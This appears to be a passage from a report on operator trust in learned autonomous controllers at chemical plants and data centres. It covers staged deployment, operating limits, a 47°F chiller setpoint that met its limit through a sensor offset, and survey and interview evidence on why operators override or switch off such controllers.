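According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, engineers trained the controllers on a detailed simulator and used it to check their stability and their behavior at the boundaries of their permitted range. The engineers then introduced the controllers to one part of the unit at a time and left the plant's interlocks in place. The accounts of Yokkaichi do not mention a boundary check, which can show whether a controller keeps pushing against its limits.

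The controllers were introduced in stages, as at the Chinese data centre, where the operator handed over a few cooling units at a time. Results for each stage would roughly show how much each added controller contributed. Engineer Live instead gives preliminary figures for the whole project, 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, without stating the baseline period.

When several controllers run one process, each one's moves disturb the part that another is meant to steady, much as reboiler heat and reflux push each other upwards in King's badly designed column. Yokogawa calls the controllers coordinated, but Gopalakrishnan described them to Chemical Processing both as "complementing each other" and as "working independently". Coordinated controllers should avoid this problem, while independent ones might avoid it only in conditions like those they trained in. An operator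 who sees an odd movement also has to work out which controller started it, and needs to know whether the others will behave normally if that one is stopped.

Gopalakrishnan also mentioned a trial at a Japanese craft brewery, where FKDPP cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. He described no limits on the controller, but the effect of such limits would be easier to test at a brewery than on a distillation column, because a brewery works in batches. It could ferment alternate batches under tight and loose temperature limits and compare their fermentation times and taste.

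The test at Yokkaichi used a separate interface package alongside CENTUM, Yokogawa's control system. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of CENTUM, on sale from 19 November 2026, that supports AI control and has AI functions built in as standard. This should make a learned controller easier to connect, so more plants may soon use one, but engineers at each plant will still have to decide how far it may move the valves.

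## What operators and engineers said about unexpected actions

No operator took over from FKDPP during its first 35 days on the butadiene column. In Yokogawa's customer story, however, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were a little nervous at first because it operated the valves in ways they had not thought of.

An article in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a refining trade magazine, credits the controller with working "without operator intervention". Both accounts can be true, because an operator who rings a colleague and then leaves the controller running has not intervened. Operators could have doubted the controller many times without taking over.

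The operators could have stopped the controller themselves, but they called to ask first. This suggests they saw the decision as the project team's, which is understandable in a test that needed at least 30 days to succeed. If most calls came in the first week, the operators were probably getting used to the controller. If the calls came in bursts, such as during rainstorms, the controller was probably behaving oddly in particular conditions, and engineers could have used the calls to find out which.

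The plant's staff say FKDPP's actions were surprising partly because it can operate two valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. An operator who moves one valve can see how that changes the level, but when both valves move together, it is hard to tell which movement did what. The staff also say that people can gain know-how by watching moves that no human would have thought of. They give no example, but the plant could check this by comparing how operators run the valves by hand now with how they ran them before 2022.

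### Colder water than usual

Dan Fuenffinger, an operator at Google's data centres, told Gamble and Gao that it was "amazing" to see the AI use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. In cold air, a cooling tower can make colder water with little extra fan power.

BCOOLER did something similar at one of the Trane sites, where it chose colder condenser water than the SOO. To check that this saved energy, Luo and colleagues compared a few moments with similar weather, load, supply temperature and number of chillers running. The whole plant used less power when the condenser-water setpoint was lower. So few moments are weak evidence, but the physics of chillers supports the same conclusion. BCOOLER's setpoint often differed significantly from the SOO's, so staff would have seen this unfamiliar behaviour regularly.

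Colder water is probably one of the easier surprises for operators to accept, because the main danger in a data centre is heat. Very cold water can cause problems such as ice in the towers, but an operator who sees it has time to ask questions. A controller that makes the water warmer than expected is more alarming.

### A setpoint of 47°F under a limit of 45°F

BCOOLER's 47°F chiller setpoint met the 45°F limit on supply water because the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the one used to check the limit. The chiller adjusts its cooling until its own sensor matches the setpoint, so when one chiller is running, its sensor reads 47°F and the other reads 45°F.

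| Chiller setpoint | Reading at the chiller | Reading on the supply water | Compared with the 45°F limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43°F | 43°F | 41°F | 4°F below |
| 45°F | 45°F | 43°F | 2°F below |
| 47°F | 47°F | 45°F | At the limit |
| 49°F | 49°F | 47°F | 2°F above |

A person who wanted supply water at 45°F would naturally set the chiller to 45°F. The water would then be 2°F colder than necessary, and the chiller would use extra power. BCOOLER had learned this offset from the plant's data, so it set the chiller to 47°F.

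An operator looking at the chiller would see a setpoint of 47°F and a reading of 47°F, both above the limit, while the supply sensor would read 45°F. The first two figures agree only because the chiller works to make them match, so their agreement is not evidence that the chiller's sensor is accurate. An operator might naturally trust them anyway and suspect the supply sensor.

The operator would still have been right to investigate. Luo and colleagues do not identify which sensor was wrong in this case, although they show another case where the readings jumped after someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. If the supply sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the water would have been at 47°F, and the building would have received water that was too warm even though BCOOLER met the limit as measured. BCOOLER's filter uses the supply sensor's readings, so it would have worked the same way whether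 or not that sensor was accurate.

When only one chiller is running, all the supply water comes from it, so the two sensors should read almost the same. Luo and colleagues plotted the two readings against each other to reveal the drift, and an operator could make the same comparison from the screen. The comparison is harder with two chillers running. Suppose both have setpoints of 47°F and equal flows, but only one has a sensor that reads 2°F high. As measured by the supply sensor, that chiller delivers water at 45°F and the other at 47°F. The mixture is at 46°F, which breaks the limit. An operator who had learned that 47°F was fine would be wrong in this case.

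What the operator learned would also stop being true if someone recalibrated the chiller's sensor. With the setpoint still at 47°F, the supply water would rise to 47°F. BCOOLER would have new readings within five minutes, but its networks would have learned mostly from data with the old offset. A cap of 45°F on the setpoint would have prevented this breach, but it would also have kept the supply water at 43°F for as long as the sensors' readings differed.

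### Surprises within the limits

The 47°F was well within the chiller's permitted range of 40 to 52°F, and the colder condenser water was within BCOOLER's limits. Google had confined its system to a narrow operating range, and rule-based limits constrained the valves at Yokkaichi. People were surprised anyway, because an operator who knows a controller's limits knows how far it can go but not which way it will move or why.

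Tighter limits could have prevented some of these surprises, but the colder water and the 47°F setpoint were also ways of saving energy. Nobody has published how much of the overall savings came from actions like these. The link between unexpected actions and savings is even weaker at Yokkaichi, because the staff do not connect any particular valve movement with the reduction in steam.

The limits also made it less risky to wait and see. Suppose stopping a controller needlessly loses 1 unit of savings, and leaving a faulty one running does 50 units of damage. An operator should stop it whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If limits reduce the possible damage to 5 units, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%. An operator who thinks one odd move in ten is a fault should stop the controller in the first case and leave it running in the second.

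This also explains why operators may be right to stop a controller even if its unexpected actions are usually correct. If 95% of the actions that look wrong are in fact correct, the 5% error rate is still above the 2% threshold, so the risk is not worth taking.

### "No worries at all"

In an interview, Yokogawa asked the plant's staff whether they had been concerned about AI controlling a real plant. One answer begins "We had no worries at all," and the next answer to that question mentions the phone calls.

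The two answers may come from different people, since Yokogawa does not say who gave each one. Four members of the production team took part, including its manager and deputy manager. They had worked on the project since 2020, whereas an operator on a night shift might have seen the controller move the valves by itself only a few times. The reasons given for not worrying were the plant's safety equipment and the option of returning to normal DCS operation, and a person could trust both without knowing why a valve had just opened.

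The answer about the calls is more credible than the claim that the operators are now comfortable. A vendor has little reason to publish the answer about the calls unless they happened, while the claim about comfort comes from a colleague speaking for the operators. The staff also put the controller's reliability at 100%, which probably reflects enthusiasm rather than measurement. They had won their company's President's Award for the project.

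The evidence from Google is one operator's remark in a post by the system's developers. Fuenffinger describes what the system achieved but doesn't say what he thought when he first saw the cold water. He ends by saying that AI improves over time and rules don't, which is also the developers' argument. There is no operator testimony from the Trane sites. Engineers found the two unexpected behaviours there by analysing BCOOLER's decisions, and the building staff may never have noticed them.

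All these speakers were looking back on successful projects. None of them describes an odd move that turned out to be a mistake, although some probably were, so readers can't tell from these accounts how often an operator's suspicion would have been justified.

### Why operators switch off predictive controllers

Most evidence from outside these projects is about model predictive control (MPC), the most common kind of advanced process control. Like FKDPP and BCOOLER, an MPC controller adjusts several quantities together, but it does not learn by trial and error. Operators have worked with MPC for decades.

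*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues from the vendor Honeywell, the oil company Saudi Aramco and a university, explains how a correct control move can look like a mistake. In its example, steam pressure in two dryer sections controls the moisture of paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the steam to the later section reaches its limit. Two separate control loops would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second too high. Model predictive control (MPC) instead over-dries the paper at the first point so that it comes closer to target at the second.

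In an invented example, separate loops leave errors of 0 and 2 percentage points, and MPC leaves errors of −1 and 1. If the controller minimises the sum of squared errors, MPC's result is better, because its total is 2 and the separate loops' total is 4. But an operator used to separate loops sees a moisture that was on target fall below it, and may conclude that the controller has overreacted.

According to Forbes and colleagues, operators who don't understand a controller's unexpected moves may turn it off, sometimes for the rest of the shift. Others may hand over all responsibility to it and blame it for every problem. To prevent both, Forbes and colleagues recommend displaying the controller's prediction of where the process will go, highlighting the limits that constrain the controller, and discussing examples of odd but correct moves. BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint would be a good example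 to discuss.

Showing operators a model's predictions can also reduce their trust in it. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, cites a case in which operators trusted a model less after often seeing that its predictions did not match the actual condition of batteries. Starting with a simple model may be safer. According to PTQ (2025), the team at the Big West refinery began closed-loop AI optimisation with a fairly simple model for one distillation tower, and understood its moves intuitively.

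Operators can also disable a controller without switching it off. In *Switching off*, the consultant Howard Boder describes a refinery where a large optimiser had stood idle for some time. The operators had gradually tightened the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until it had almost no room to act. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. The restrictions multiply, so if operators cut the ranges of a column's top temperature and reboiler flow to a fifth each, only 4% of the original combinations remain.

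The same could happen to a learned controller. Some of BCOOLER's constraints depended on values that the facility manager chose, so a nervous manager could have gradually tightened them. Boder describes locking the limits instead, so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. Few sites do this. Locking stops operators from using their judgement about limits, but switching off is visible and forces engineers to deal with the complaint.

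Older figures in Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* show that advanced controllers were running 86% of the time on average in a Shell survey and 77% of the time in a study of ethylene plants. At 77%, a controller is off for about 84 days a year. Some of that time is due to maintenance and faulty instruments, so the figures don't measure distrust. Still, 35 days without a takeover at Yokkaichi looks unusual by comparison.

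### Moves that were wrong for the plant

Operators sometimes know things that a controller cannot measure. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, gave an example in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*. A belt broke on a fan that cooled part of a process unit. The operator realised that the advanced controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, and adjusted the controller to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. Strobhar also recalled an operator whose only explanation for a cut in the feed was that the controller had made it.

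Cutting the feed would presumably have been within the controller's limits and consistent with its model, but unnecessary because the repair was under way. The operator could prevent the cut only because they had predicted it, which is a practical reason to want a predictable controller.

In the same article, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, argues that operators must turn off a system when it does something they can't explain, because their job is to keep the plant safe and running. He was talking about AI systems that recommend actions to people, and was criticising a vendor's product at that vendor's conference. By his standard, the operators at Yokkaichi should have stopped the controller instead of telephoning. That would have been safer on the first day, but it would have given them less chance to learn from the controller's actions.

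### Surveys and studies of 2025 and 2026

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) gives the most direct figure on learned controllers. It describes a car-manufacturing system that has managed them on ten production lines since 2023. Before deploying a policy, the system runs an "operator-trust" check, which penalises the policy for the average size of its setpoint changes. When engineers switched this check off for a six-month evaluation at one facility, operators overrode 23% of the deployed policies, although every one had met the thresholds for accuracy and for keeping the process within its tolerances.

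This suggests that a controller can pass every technical test and still move in ways that operators won't accept. It also supports penalising large movements to win operators' acceptance, though the BCOOLER and FKDPP developers did not test whether this works. The evidence comes from the system's own developers and covers one facility, and the check's benefit depends on how often operators override policies when it is on. The check may also reject worthwhile large moves.

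Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, in *Process industry disrupted* (2025), provide a more independent view. They observed and interviewed staff at a chemical plant and a pharmaceutical plant, mostly by video because of the pandemic. A manager at the chemical plant described operators as having a "very healthy kind of reluctance or even aversion" to technology that isn't transparent. He explained that their training consists of scripts for particular situations, and that any innovation changes the script. At the pharmaceutical plant, a data analyst complained that a model may alert an operator that a process needs attention without being able to show why.

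Both plants were working with tools that analyse data to support decisions, and an operator can ignore such a tool more easily than a valve that moves by itself. Much of what the study reports about operators comes from managers and engineers. When a researcher asked for operators to attend a meeting about a new tool, the plant's engineers replied that this was hard to arrange because operators had little access to video calls. One engineer thought control room operators shouldn't change anything unless something went wrong.

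The study also helps explain why independent testimony is so scarce. The researchers built relationships with six companies, but four turned them down because the work seemed too academic or exploratory. Most had no AI yet, and those with new tools weren't ready to have them studied. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) found similar reluctance among data-centre companies, which fear that sharing results would give away a competitive advantage.

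Uptime, which certifies and advises data centres, asked their operators which decisions they would allow an adequately trained AI to make.

| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed decisions | 6% | 9% |

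According to the 2026 report, the setpoint question covered changes within pre-defined ranges, so more than two-thirds of respondents would refuse such changes even with action limits in place. About 600 people answered each year, so the fall from 35% to 31% could easily be chance. Uptime attributes the growing caution to reports of errors by AI systems in other businesses. The survey did not specify the type of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots, and few had experience of AI built for data centres. Their answers therefore show how sceptical operators would be of a new controller, but not how they would feel after working with one for a year.

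The same survey found that, on average, more than 90% of respondents were very or mostly confident in their operational data. That confidence may be justified, but it would make a case like the 47°F setpoint harder to recognise, because an operator who trusts the sensors will blame the controller first.

Interviews and surveys collect opinions about controllers. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control, and human operators* (2020), Ranjan and Kaisare propose observing operators directly. They connected a simulated chemical process under MPC to a screen like that of a DCS, which also displays the controller's actions. The system records every keystroke and mouse movement, and researchers can add eye trackers. Researchers could also use it to test predictability by pausing the simulation before each of the controller's moves and asking the operator to predict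 it. Repeating this over several weeks, with tight and loose limits, would show whether operators learn to predict an optimising controller or only stop worrying about it.
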